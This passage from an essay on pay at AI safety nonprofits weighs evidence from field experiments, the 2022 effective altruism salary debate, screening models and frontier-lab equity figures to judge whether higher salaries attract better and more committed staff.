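The higher wage also attracted people who were more conscientious and emotionally stable. The number of applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos in their last job rose from about three per locality to six. That increase matters more to a selective employer than a change in the average applicant, whom it will reject anyway.

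The exam measured public-service motivation by how far applicants agreed with 40 statements on topics such as social justice, compassion and self-sacrifice. Higher pay did not lower this score and seems to have raised it slightly. Results on other measures of generosity were mixed. Applicants who saw the higher wage were less likely to have done charity work and about as likely to have volunteered. In imaginary games, they gave away about as much money and cooperated a little more. Applicants may have flattered themselves, but that would distort the comparison only if the higher-wage group did so more.

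In the Mexican study's model, the effect of higher pay on applicants' motivation depends on whether able people also tend to be more public-spirited. If they do, higher pay can attract more of both qualities, but if the two are unrelated, it lowers applicants' average motivation. The Mexican results fit the first case, and nobody has shown which case fits AI safety.

Acceptances rose from 43 to 58 per cent, mostly because recruiters could reach more of the candidates three or four weeks after the exam. Those they couldn't reach may have found other work or lost interest. Outright refusals hardly changed. A nonprofit that takes two months to make an offer might get some of the same benefit by deciding faster.

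Pay mattered most when the job was far from home. Of the people recruiters reached, about 80 per cent accepted a post within 100 kilometres at either wage. Beyond 200 kilometres, acceptance fell to 25 per cent at the lower wage and stayed around 80 per cent at the higher one.

A third more pay brought 26 per cent more applicants and a 35 per cent higher acceptance rate, which together make about 71 per cent more recruits, an elasticity of about 2.15. The true figure could easily be lower, because the rise in applicants may have been chance, and the higher acceptance rate alone gives an elasticity of 1.07. At 2.15, a nonprofit with 20 staff each earning $150,000 would have to raise pay by about 2.3 per cent to attract a 21st. If everyone got the raise, the extra person would add about $223,000 a year to the payroll, almost 50 per cent more than their own salary.

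The Mexican experiment supports the claim that better-paid jobs attract more able applicants, but the size of the effect probably doesn't apply to AI safety nonprofits, which recruit in a very different market. Only 14 per cent of the applicants in Mexico had a job when they applied, and the raise lifted the wage from roughly the 65th to the 80th percentile of local earnings. An engineer who could earn $400,000 at a lab may respond much less when a nonprofit raises its offer from $150,000 to $200,000, which is still only half the lab's pay.

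### Performance and retention

The Mexican study did not follow recruits into the job. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL, notes that the applicants who looked more capable may not have performed better. An experiment in Zambia did measure performance. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* reports that health workers attracted by a civil service career were more skilled and ambitious than those attracted by "doing good", delivered more services and achieved better health outcomes. This supports higher salaries only indirectly, because the attraction was the prospect of a career.

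Estimates of how much pay affects staff numbers vary too widely among nurses and teachers to give a safety nonprofit much guidance on salaries. Staff numbers also depend on departures as well as recruitment. Dal Bó and colleagues cite estimates that 10 per cent higher pay brought American veterans' hospitals between zero and 2 per cent more nursing labour. The figure was 14 per cent for Norwegian teachers, and nearly 39 per cent in the long run for nurses at individual American hospitals.

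There is less evidence about charities that hire graduates with good outside options. A manager at an American charity with about 130 staff recalled that complaints about pay were common only in departments where people worked long hours and had skills that companies wanted. Turnover seemed highest in accounting, where staff had little direct contact with the charity's work. If safety nonprofits are similar, a raise would do more to keep accountants than researchers who love the work, unless those researchers have job offers from AI labs.

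### When the first choice is worth the money

If a nonprofit loses its first choice over pay, it can usually hire the second. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders how much money would compensate their organisation for having to do so, and for leaving the post empty:

| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
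|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second, mean | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| First choice instead of second, median | $50,000 | $225,000 |
| First choice instead of nobody, mean | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |

These values presumably cover a person's whole time in the job. If a nonprofit pays its first choice $200,000 instead of $150,000 and they stay three years, it spends an extra $150,000. Going by the mean answers, that is too much for a junior post but well worth it for a senior one. If two colleagues must get the same raise, the total rises to $450,000, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the senior hire. If all 20 colleagues must get it, the total is $3.15 million.

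The comparison assumes that the candidate would have refused the lower salary. The raise in Mexico was also a third, so its acceptance rates can serve as an illustration. Suppose 43 of every 100 first choices would accept $150,000 and 58 would accept $200,000. If nonprofits offered all 100 the higher salary, they would pay 58 people an extra $150,000 each over three years to gain 15 people, or $580,000 per person gained. That is more than the average benefit even for a senior post. If employers could tell who needed the extra money and offer it only to them, each person gained would cost $150,000. Raising offers case by case is therefore much cheaper than raising the whole pay scale. But it does nothing for people who never apply, and it invites the same comparisons between colleagues that make a single high salary expensive.

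The survey answers are probably too high. Respondents told Rethink Priorities that the questions were hard, and many of them had come to the meeting for their knowledge of branding and funding, not technical research. Employers also know what their first choice went on to achieve, but not what the person they rejected would have achieved. Hiring processes can also pick the wrong person. If a process would choose someone else when repeated with different test questions, the winner probably isn't much better than the runner-up.

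The gap in ability between the best two applicants depends on how ability varies across the whole pool. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated random pools of applicants to measure this gap. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap shrank as more people applied and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a lognormal distribution with a long enough tail of exceptional people, the gap grew with the number of applicants, so a post with 500 applicants could be harder to refill than one with 50. Errors in judging candidates reduced the gap in both cases.

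Research seems closer to the lognormal case than most office work is. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), based on an informal review of the evidence, estimates that the best tenth of workers produce about a quarter of all output in many regular jobs, and between a third and nearly all of it in fields with longer tails, including science. Some of that difference is due to luck, which an employer can't select for. But scientists' early results predict their later output to some extent, so an employer has some chance of recognising exceptional researchers in advance.

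Recruiters report different gaps between their top candidates. Someone at Rethink Priorities who hires mostly for operations often makes a fairly arbitrary choice among several good candidates for junior posts. But the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which also hires for many roles outside research, couldn't remember a case where the top two were indistinguishable, and guessed that the best might often be twice as useful. The seniority and demands of a post may affect the gap as much as whether it involves research. A head of operations whose mistakes could delay every project may be harder to replace than a junior researcher with a well-defined task.

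The value of offering higher pay also depends on how many posts a nonprofit is filling. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. A nonprofit hiring ten junior researchers therefore loses little if the tenth turns it down over salary, because the eleventh will be nearly as good. It has much more reason to pay extra for the one person who can supervise all ten.

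## Whether low pay selects for commitment

Advocates of pay restraint can accept that higher salaries attract more capable people and still worry that they attract people who care less about the work. They argue that committed people will take a low salary and most others won't, so an employer can use low pay to filter out less committed applicants. Economists call this screening, or offering terms that only people with the desired trait will accept. A costly signal is similar, but the worker acts first, for example by volunteering for a pay cut.

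Commitment here means caring enough about reducing risks from AI to put it ahead of interesting puzzles, status or comfort when they conflict.

### What accepting low pay reveals

Let m be the most a worker would give up each year for the sake of the cause. Since the break-even salary is what would satisfy them on self-interest alone, they accept the job if

pay ≥ break-even salary − m

When someone accepts an offer, the employer therefore learns only that m is at least that person's break-even salary minus the pay. How much a given salary reveals depends on the applicant's break-even salary. The research engineer with the start-up offer had a break-even salary of $215,000. If they accept $190,000, the cause is worth at least $25,000 a year to them, and if they accept $150,000, it is worth at least $65,000. The philosopher with a break-even salary of $100,000 would reveal nothing about their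 commitment by accepting $120,000, or even $100,000.

Low pay sorts people purely by commitment only if committed and uncommitted people have similar break-even salaries and are equally able to live on the money. Someone who wants research freedom, or a few years' experience before applying to a lab, may accept a low salary without caring much about safety.

The best-known version of the screening argument comes from *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations* (Handy and Katz, 1998), which argued that nonprofits can attract more committed managers by paying them less. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), a study of executive directors at Canadian nonprofits, describes an important condition: the employer should combine low money wages with benefits specific to the institution. A safety nonprofit could offer computing power for staff members' own safety experiments,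 which is worth little to someone who doesn't want to run any. Free lunches would be a poor choice because everyone likes them, and an employer that cuts salaries to fund general perks may attract people who want the perks, whether or not they are committed to safety.

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, a 2005 paper, modelled how an employer should pay a worker who cares about its mission. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the project succeeds, and bears a personal cost of e²/2. The employer can't observe effort but can pay a bonus b for success. If success is worth θ to the worker for its own sake, they choose

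e = b + θ

The bonus and the worker's own motivation, θ, are therefore perfect substitutes. If success is worth π to the employer and the worker has poor outside offers, the best bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. With π = 0.6, a worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while a worker with θ = 0.2 gets 0.2 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If both have equally good outside offers that the employer must match, they work equally hard, but the motivated worker accepts a bonus 0.2 lower.

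The model is often associated with screening, but it assumes that employers can observe motivation perfectly. It explains why committed staff may cost less once an employer has found them, but it doesn't show that offering lower pay is a good way to find them.

Workers in the model also care more about some missions than others. Someone who would take a large pay cut to work on AI control might want full pay for work on policy, so low pay may select for agreement with an employer's approach. This agreement makes people work harder, but Besley and Ghatak warn that it can also make an organisation resist change. A safety nonprofit whose staff all took pay cuts to work on one research programme may find it hard to drop the programme when newer AI systems make it obsolete.

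### An example with 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people apply to a safety nonprofit offering $200,000, and 40 of them are committed. Suppose also that if it offered $150,000 instead, half of the committed people and a tenth of the others would still apply.

| | At $200,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Committed applicants | 40 | 20 |
| Other applicants | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 26 |
| Committed share | 40% | 77% |

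If an employer can't tell who is committed and picks at random from either pool, paying less nearly doubles its chance of hiring someone committed. An employer that can reliably identify committed people should prefer the larger pool if it can afford the salaries, because that pool includes the smaller pool's 20 committed people and 20 more.

How much the missing 20 matter depends on how able they are. If low pay drives away committed people regardless of ability, and ability follows a normal distribution, the best of the remaining 20 will on average be only about 0.3 standard deviations less able than the best of the original 40. But able people tend to have better offers, so they are more likely to leave. In the extreme case where the 20 most able people leave, the best of those remaining is about average for the original 40.

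The number of posts matters too. Twenty committed applicants are enough for one vacancy, but a nonprofit filling 25 posts would have to hire almost everyone in the smaller pool, including at least five uncommitted people, and could hardly select for ability.

The employer must also consider how much worse an uncommitted hire would be. Suppose a committed person's work is worth $500,000 a year. Choosing at random from the low-pay pool raises the chance of getting such a person by 37 percentage points, so the expected gain is 37 per cent of the difference in value between the two kinds of hire:

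| Value of an uncommitted person's work | Gain per hire from the low-pay pool |
|---|---|
| $450,000 | $18,000 |
| $300,000 | $74,000 |
| Nothing | $185,000 |

The employer also saves $50,000 in salary, so in the middle row low pay is worth $124,000 a year per hire. The higher salary is better only if it attracts people whose work is worth at least that much more for other reasons, such as ability. In the top row, their work would need to be worth at least $68,000 more.

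### Work that is hard to check

The top row might describe an accountant, who still has to make the books balance after losing interest in the mission, because an auditor will notice if they don't. Safety research is often closer to the lower rows. If a researcher tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon and finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the researcher may not have tried very hard. A manager may struggle to tell which, and it may take years to find out.

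Researchers' choice of what to study is even harder to supervise. A researcher can spend a year on an elegant problem and produce good papers without making anyone safer. Reviewers will check whether the results are correct, but they have less reason to ask whether another project would have been more useful.

Besley and Ghatak's formula shows why this makes commitment more important. The formula assumes the employer can see whether the project succeeded. If the employer can't, it has no basis for a bonus, so the bonus b is zero and effort equals θ, the worker's own motivation. A worker who doesn't care about the mission then does nothing. Real researchers also care about their reputations and what their colleagues think, so the formula overstates the effect, but the direction is right.

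Some work at a safety nonprofit is easy to check. Colleagues can test an engineer's code, and attendees notice if a conference is badly organised. Commitment can also distort judgement, because someone who has given up $200,000 a year to work on a danger may be reluctant to conclude that it is smaller than they thought.

### The 2022 debate about high salaries

Ozden's 2022 post, *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, applied the screening argument to effective altruism. He worried that high pay would change an organisation's culture, largely because he had seen two people whose values differed from their colleagues' disrupt the work of ten and nearly drive out some of the best performers.

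He later clarified that he favoured moderate salaries rather than low ones. He was concerned about organisations regularly paying more than $150,000, or more than 120 per cent of the market rate. He had no objection to salaries of around $80,000, and thought pay should always cover the material needs of staff and their dependants. He also allowed that if AI is likely to become dangerous very soon, hiring less committed people might be worth it.

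His proposed scale would pay up to 80 per cent of a person's market rate, with the percentage falling as the market rate rose. Someone who could earn $200,000 might get 60 per cent, or $120,000. This would test the commitment of highly paid people most. Ignoring other benefits of the job, they would have to value the cause at $80,000 a year, while someone with a market rate of $80,000 would get $64,000 and have to value it at $16,000. The scale would keep top salaries modest, but it would put off more of the experienced people whom safety nonprofits find hardest to hire.

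Ozden also mentioned that high pay might repel committed people by making them think they aren't needed, since a well-paid post will probably attract good candidates anyway. This could happen, though someone who thinks like that could also take the job and donate part of the salary.

Schubert replied that Ozden was equating willingness to accept lower pay with sharing the organisation's values. He argued that some highly committed people would refuse a low salary, and that many people from the wider charity world would accept one without sharing effective altruism's principles. Ozden doubted that many people would want to work on something as unusual as AI safety when they could work on climate change for similar pay. Schubert's impression was that a fair number of applicants had only a shallow understanding of effective altruism, and that a moderate salary didn't deter them because their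 alternative was another charity.

Schubert supported his argument with surveys he had conducted with the psychologist Lucius Caviola and other colleagues. The surveys measured expansive altruism, which is willingness to use one's own time or money to help others, including distant strangers. They also measured effectiveness-focus, which is willingness to choose whatever helps most, even when another option is more appealing. Among American adults recruited online, the correlation between the two was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among 96 students at New York University it was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

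If both traits follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.23 means that someone with above-average altruism has about a 57 per cent chance of also being above average in effectiveness-focus, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected if the traits were unrelated. Even if low salaries selected perfectly for altruism, they would therefore do little to select people who choose their projects well.

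More direct evidence comes from a task in the same surveys, in which 259 people could keep money or donate it. The amount they gave correlated at 0.34 with expansive altruism and only 0.09 with effectiveness-focus. Willingness to give up money seems to be some indication of how much people care, but very little indication of how carefully they direct their help.

A commenter objected that a correlation of 0.24, roughly the figure Schubert had in mind, is fairly large for personality research. The researchers had also chosen survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. A similar measure of altruism correlated at 0.39 with effectiveness-focus, but even that would raise the 57 per cent only to about 63.

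The surveys may exaggerate the problem for employers who recruit mainly within effective altruism. Of the 226 effective altruists surveyed, 81 per cent scored at least 5 out of 7 on both traits, compared with 14 per cent of the general sample. A nonprofit that advertises widely has more reason to worry about altruistic applicants with poor judgement.

Ozden accepted much of this and said he had been conflating the two things, but he still thought willingness to accept less pay was an important factor. In what may be the best defence of his position, another commenter argued that imitating an effective altruist in an interview gets easier as more people learn how they talk, while accepting less money still means giving up income. Willingness to accept low pay could therefore add useful evidence of commitment, even if it is a poor guide by itself.

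### Experiments in Uganda and Zambia

Two field experiments with community health workers tested whether better rewards drive away people who want to help others. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that they did in Uganda. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reported the Zambian experiment mentioned earlier, which varied career prospects rather than wages.

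The Ugandan experiment took place in 2012 at BRAC, a large development charity that recruits part-time health promoters from its women's microfinance groups. Promoters visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Their earnings vary widely, so BRAC could advertise the same job with different figures. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, one version of the leaflet said that promoters earned up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another said up to 30,000, and a third said at least 7,000. Researchers randomly assigned the three versions to groups, and 4,863 women had a chance to apply.

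Advertising higher earnings increased the number of applicants by 36 per cent, according to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*. But it made women who had volunteered in health before less likely to apply, while making other women more likely to. A separate group of 6,845 women read the job leaflets but could not apply. Those who saw the highest earnings figure were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of helping the community, up from about 40 per cent.

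Promoters recruited with the lowest figure also did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and stayed longer. After two years, those recruited with the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Ashraf and colleagues attribute this gap to an unwelcome surprise about earnings, since few promoters could have made 200,000 shillings. A nonprofit that advertises a high salary and then pays it would not cause that disappointment.

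Zambia's government was creating a new kind of health worker and wanted two in each of 167 communities. Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters in one group emphasised serving the community, and those in the other emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned pay. All the workers hired trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so later differences in performance should reflect who applied, not what they expected to gain by working hard.

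The career posters attracted applicants with higher exam scores, 24.8 points on average against 23.3. These applicants scored slightly lower on average for prosociality, or concern for the community, at 2.34 against 2.51, but this difference could be due to chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results, there was no difference in prosociality.

Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives. A very able person who still applies must care a lot about the community, whichever poster they saw. Better rewards bring in more such people, as well as less able people who care less. An employer that hires at random from this pool may get staff who are less prosocial, but one that hires the most able applicants won't. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the estimates for applicants of different ability are imprecise.

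The selection panels favoured ability. The workers recruited with career posters made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30 per cent more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of underweight young children fell by 25 per cent.

| | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| What the advertisements varied | Earnings | Career prospects |
| Applicants per post | About 2 with the lowest figure, 3 with the highest | 7.4 overall |
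| Prosociality with better rewards | Fewer past health volunteers applied | No clear difference |
| Performance with better rewards | Worse | Better |
| Retention with better rewards | Worse | No difference |

The number of applicants may explain part of the contrast. BRAC's recruiters had only two or three women to choose from for each post, so they had little chance to reject the less motivated ones. Safety nonprofits are extremely selective, which makes them more like the Zambian case in this respect. Their applicants also tend to know a lot about the organisation already, so a high salary is less likely to change their view of its purpose. In the Mexican recruitment drive, which did vary wages, there was no fall in applicants' public-service motivation at the higher wage.

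The Zambian evidence is less reassuring for AI safety nonprofits that hire ambitious people. The health workers had few ways to use the job as a stepping stone, and by 2019 only five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training. Safety researchers who want to advance their careers have much better opportunities to leave, so a nonprofit could lose more of its ambitious recruits.

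Selection may also matter less than what happens after hiring. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a presentation about largely unpaid agricultural workers, describes an experiment in which community monitoring and financial incentives mattered but changes to recruitment had little effect. Monitoring is harder in safety research, for the reasons already given, but a nonprofit could, for example, have outsiders review its projects regularly.

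### Who can afford to accept less

Under the screening argument, refusing a low salary is evidence of weak commitment, but some people refuse because they can't afford to accept. Three equally committed people might each be offered $150,000 instead of $200,000, ignoring tax. The first has no other income and no large obligations, so the cut takes 25 per cent of the money they can spend freely. The second has a partner who earns $150,000, so the cut takes 14 per cent. The third spends $90,000 a year on childcare, debts and a parent's care, so the cut takes 45 per cent. The third person would make by far the largest sacrifice by accepting, and is the most likely to refuse.

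This could account for all the committed people who left in the example with 100 applicants. Suppose half of the 40 committed applicants, and half of the 60 others, could live on $150,000. The 20 committed applicants who couldn't would leave, even though they care just as much as the 20 who could. If those 20 stay, along with six of the others who can afford to, the committed share rises from 40 to 77 per cent, as before, and the share who can afford the lower salary rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

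People replying to Ozden gave real cases of this problem. One knew effective altruists who supported children, ageing parents, a disabled spouse or a spouse whose visa didn't allow them to work. Another wanted to afford a house and a family while spending nearly every waking hour on the cause. This second commenter thought the movement's attitude to pay was biased against people over 25, and that this largely explained why it had so few experienced managers and entrepreneurs. That is probably too strong, since the movement is young for other reasons too. But a screen that excludes people with families hurts nonprofits that are short of senior staff.

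Ozden had spent two and a half years as a climate and animal rights organiser on about £800 a month, and he cited this as evidence that important work can attract people even when it pays very little. His experience supports that claim, but it doesn't show how many equally committed people couldn't live on £800 a month.

Accepting low pay is also weaker evidence of commitment when the applicant is wealthy. Many Anthropic employees will soon have enough money from their shares to work for nothing. If one of them joins a nonprofit for $100,000, accepting that salary says little about their commitment, although leaving a well-paid job at the lab may be good evidence of it. An employer that wants to use pay as evidence should consider what the applicant is giving up and how much the loss matters to them. That requires knowing about their other offers and their finances, and few applicants would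 welcome questions about their finances.

### Interviews and work trials

Schubert recommended testing for the desired traits directly, for example by examining whether applicants can overcome their own biases, though he conceded that this is hard. Ozden doubted whether any recruiter can distinguish someone who is 7 out of 10 for altruism from someone who is 8.

A direct test doesn't need to be that precise to compete with low pay. In the example, low pay is five times as likely to keep a committed person as an uncommitted one. Any other test with the same ratio would produce the same 77 per cent, and would be better if it kept more than half of the committed people. The table applies some invented pass rates to the original 100 applicants:

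| Screen | Committed people kept | Others kept | Left in the pool | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | 50% | 10% | 26 | 77% |
| Moderate pay | 80% | 50% | 62 | 52% |
| Interview | 80% | 40% | 56 | 57% |
| Work trial | 80% | 15% | 41 | 78% |
| Interview and work trial | 64% | 6% | 29 | 88% |

The last row assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Someone who is good at pretending might pass both, in which case combining them would help less.

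Interviews are the easier of the two to fool. Caviola's team warned that applicants could easily game its questionnaire and suggested performance tests instead. The Zambian selection panels were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose an applicant who ranked among the top three for exam results, but only about 3 to 7 points more likely to choose one who ranked among the top three for prosociality. The panels may have cared less about prosociality, or may have been unable to see it. An interviewer will probably learn more by asking about what an applicant has done, such as which promising project they abandoned and why, and then checking the answer with a former colleague.

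In a work trial, an applicant does a sample of the job, usually for a few days. A safety nonprofit could give applicants an experiment that seems to work but has a hidden flaw, and see whether they look for the flaw and report it. This tests judgement and honesty as well as skill. It tests motivation less well, because people can be diligent for a few days when a job depends on it.

A long or unpaid trial also favours people with savings and free time, so it can have the same main fault as low pay. A short, paid trial avoids most of that. If it costs $3,000 per person, testing ten finalists costs $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 the lower salary would save in one year. But the employer pays for the trial once and the higher salary every year, so paying for both makes sense only if the larger pool of applicants contains better people.

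One advantage of low pay over interviews and trials is that it continues to screen for commitment after people join. Someone who loses interest in AI safety after three years has more reason to leave for a $240,000 job if they earn $150,000 than if they earn $230,000. But a colleague who is still committed and needs more money after having twins has the same reason to leave.

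## Competing with frontier labs for staff

The difference in salary may be the smaller part of what a researcher gives up by choosing a safety nonprofit over a lab, because labs also pay in equity, a stake in the company. Total pay includes base salary, any bonus and equity. A nonprofit can match a lab's base salary and still offer less than half the lab's total pay.

### Salary, bonuses and shares

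In August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers, an experienced grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Total pay is much higher. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates it at about $1 million a year for ordinary researchers at frontier labs, based on what employees in two OpenAI grades reported on Levels.fyi.

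| Role | Base salary | Total pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff software engineer at Anthropic | $320,000 to $405,000 | no figure |
| Senior technical safety researcher at a top lab | no figure | $500,000 to more than $1 million |
| Ordinary researcher at a frontier lab | no figure | about $1 million |
| Star researcher | no figure | more than $30 million |

The figure for safety researchers comes from Zero G Talent. It overlaps with Epoch AI's figure for ordinary researchers, probably more because both estimates are rough than because of the value of seniority. Epoch AI doesn't separate bonuses from shares, but together they make up 60 to 68 per cent of OpenAI researchers' pay if those researchers have base salaries like those of Anthropic's engineers.

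Stock makes up an even larger share of pay for elite researchers. Meta's offers to them in 2025 were typically worth tens of millions of dollars, most of it in stock, according to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025). Sanders and Schneier cite a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to a start-up's co-founder. Very few people get such offers, so they are a poor benchmark for a nonprofit's pay scale.

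### Why stars earn so much

Epoch AI uses the superstar effect, an idea from the economist Sherwin Rosen, to explain how a star can earn thirty times as much as a colleague without being anywhere near thirty times as good. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and when hiring more people can't make up for their being slightly less able. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, but most people don't know who came second.

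AI research meets both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, so an improvement worth ten cents a year to each of them is worth nearly $100 million a year. Labs also have too little computing power to test every idea. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments. A very good researcher would learn something useful from two of them, and a star would learn something useful from three. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little if both would learn from the same two experiments.

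Competition between labs raises pay further, because a lab that expects the winner to take most of an enormous market will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. Star researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good measure of researchers' quality, so it can't say how much of their pay each factor explains.

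If this account is right, a lab's offer is weak evidence of what someone would be worth to a safety nonprofit. Part of what the lab is buying, such as a rival's secrets, has no value to a charity. Some safety work does reach a huge market. If every lab adopted one nonprofit's test for dangerous capabilities, a small improvement in the test could matter to everyone who uses AI. But those people wouldn't pay the nonprofit, so a funder would have to decide that the improvement was worth the money.

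### How shares widen the gap after hiring

Lab employees' shares vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments by staying. At Anthropic, nothing vests for the first six months. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety after four months, left with no Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some employees instead have options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. That price averages $2.91 across Anthropic's outstanding options, so an employee who buys a share at that price when shares trade at $83 gains about $80.

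Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but in February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A public listing creates a permanent market for shares, and Anthropic's began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock that day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (2026).

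OpenAI has not gone public yet. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would do so in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it wanted in its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

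News reports at the time of Anthropic's listing put its employees' equity at an average of $44 million each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the calculation. Anthropic had about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion unvested stock units, which at $83 each come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average ignores tax and the $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options. It also doesn't show what any individual holds, because Anthropic published only the totals. People who joined early hold far more than recent recruits. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, while The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* cites unnamed experts for a range of $10 million to $35 million for people hired in the past two years.

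Such sums are possible because a lab usually fixes the number of shares when it hires someone, and the shares can then rise in value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. The May figure included $65 billion of new money, so the existing shares had become roughly 2.4 times as valuable.

Suppose a researcher can earn $400,000 a year at METR, or the same base salary at a lab plus $2.4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. The lab job would pay $1 million a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for an ordinary researcher. The table shows a year's pay in thousands of dollars if the share price stays the same, if it rises as Anthropic's did that spring, and if it falls by 80 per cent, the crash Chen asked safety grantmakers to consider.

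| | Price unchanged | Price up 2.4 times | Price down 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab salary | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Lab shares | 600 | 1,440 | 120 |
| METR salary | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Pay gap | 600 | 1,440 | 120 |

The researcher has to choose without knowing what the shares will be worth. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30. A cautious person might consider $600,000 of shares worth no more than $400,000 in cash. METR would then have to pay that person $800,000 a year, rather than $1 million, to match the lab.

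The gap is hardest to close for people already at a lab. After two years, half of this researcher's grant would still be unvested. If the price had risen 2.4 times, that half would be worth $2.88 million, and they would lose all of it by moving to METR. Someone who stays for that reason, despite believing they would do more good at METR, is in job lock.

A listing can also reduce job lock. An employee who has sold several million dollars of shares needs the next million less and can live comfortably on a nonprofit salary. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, which comes to $4.4 million on the average holding of $44 million. Nonprofits may therefore find it easier to recruit from Anthropic in 2027, when staff can sell more, even if the pay gap does not narrow.

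A nonprofit can't compete by offering its own equity, because nobody owns it. US law also forbids it to share its surplus among insiders. It could promise a cash bonus tied to a lab's share price, but donors would have to fund it, and staff would profit from the success of a company they might need to criticise.

### METR's pay and hiring

METR has tried to close the part of the pay gap that it can. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, and its advertised pay for researchers has risen steeply since. The table draws on METR's *ML Research Engineer/Scientist* advertisement (apparently from late 2023, judging by its wording), its advertisement for a research scientist, and its later list of open roles. The last two rows come from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* and *Member of Technical Staff*. All the dates except March 2026 are approximate.

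| Date | Role | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000 to $276,000 |
| By May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000 to $365,000 |
| By April 2025 | Machine learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000 to $276,000 |
| By April 2025 | Senior version of the same role | $276,000 to $420,000 |
| Late 2025 or early 2026 | Member of technical staff, research | $250,000 to $450,000 |
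| March 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548 to $503,116 |

METR has merged its junior, senior and leading research roles into one advertisement, so the rise in the top of the range from $276,000 to $503,116 exaggerates the increase in pay. In a fairer comparison, which treats the two roles of April 2025 as a single range of $158,000 to $420,000, the top has risen by 20 per cent and the bottom by 81 per cent. METR has either raised pay most for its less experienced researchers or stopped looking for them. Its lowest advertised salary is now slightly more than Redwood's chief executive received in 2024. Before March, METR was also open to paying exceptional people "much higher" than the stated range.

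METR's *Careers* promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which seems accurate. METR's March 2026 range extends above and below the $320,000 to $405,000 that Anthropic was offering experienced engineers, though the jobs differ. The promise covers only base salary, but METR also matches employees' pension contributions up to 8 per cent of salary, which is worth nearly $23,000 a year to someone at the bottom of the range.

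In August 2026 Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but still couldn't find enough people to hire, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview. METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes said it would ideally be many times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

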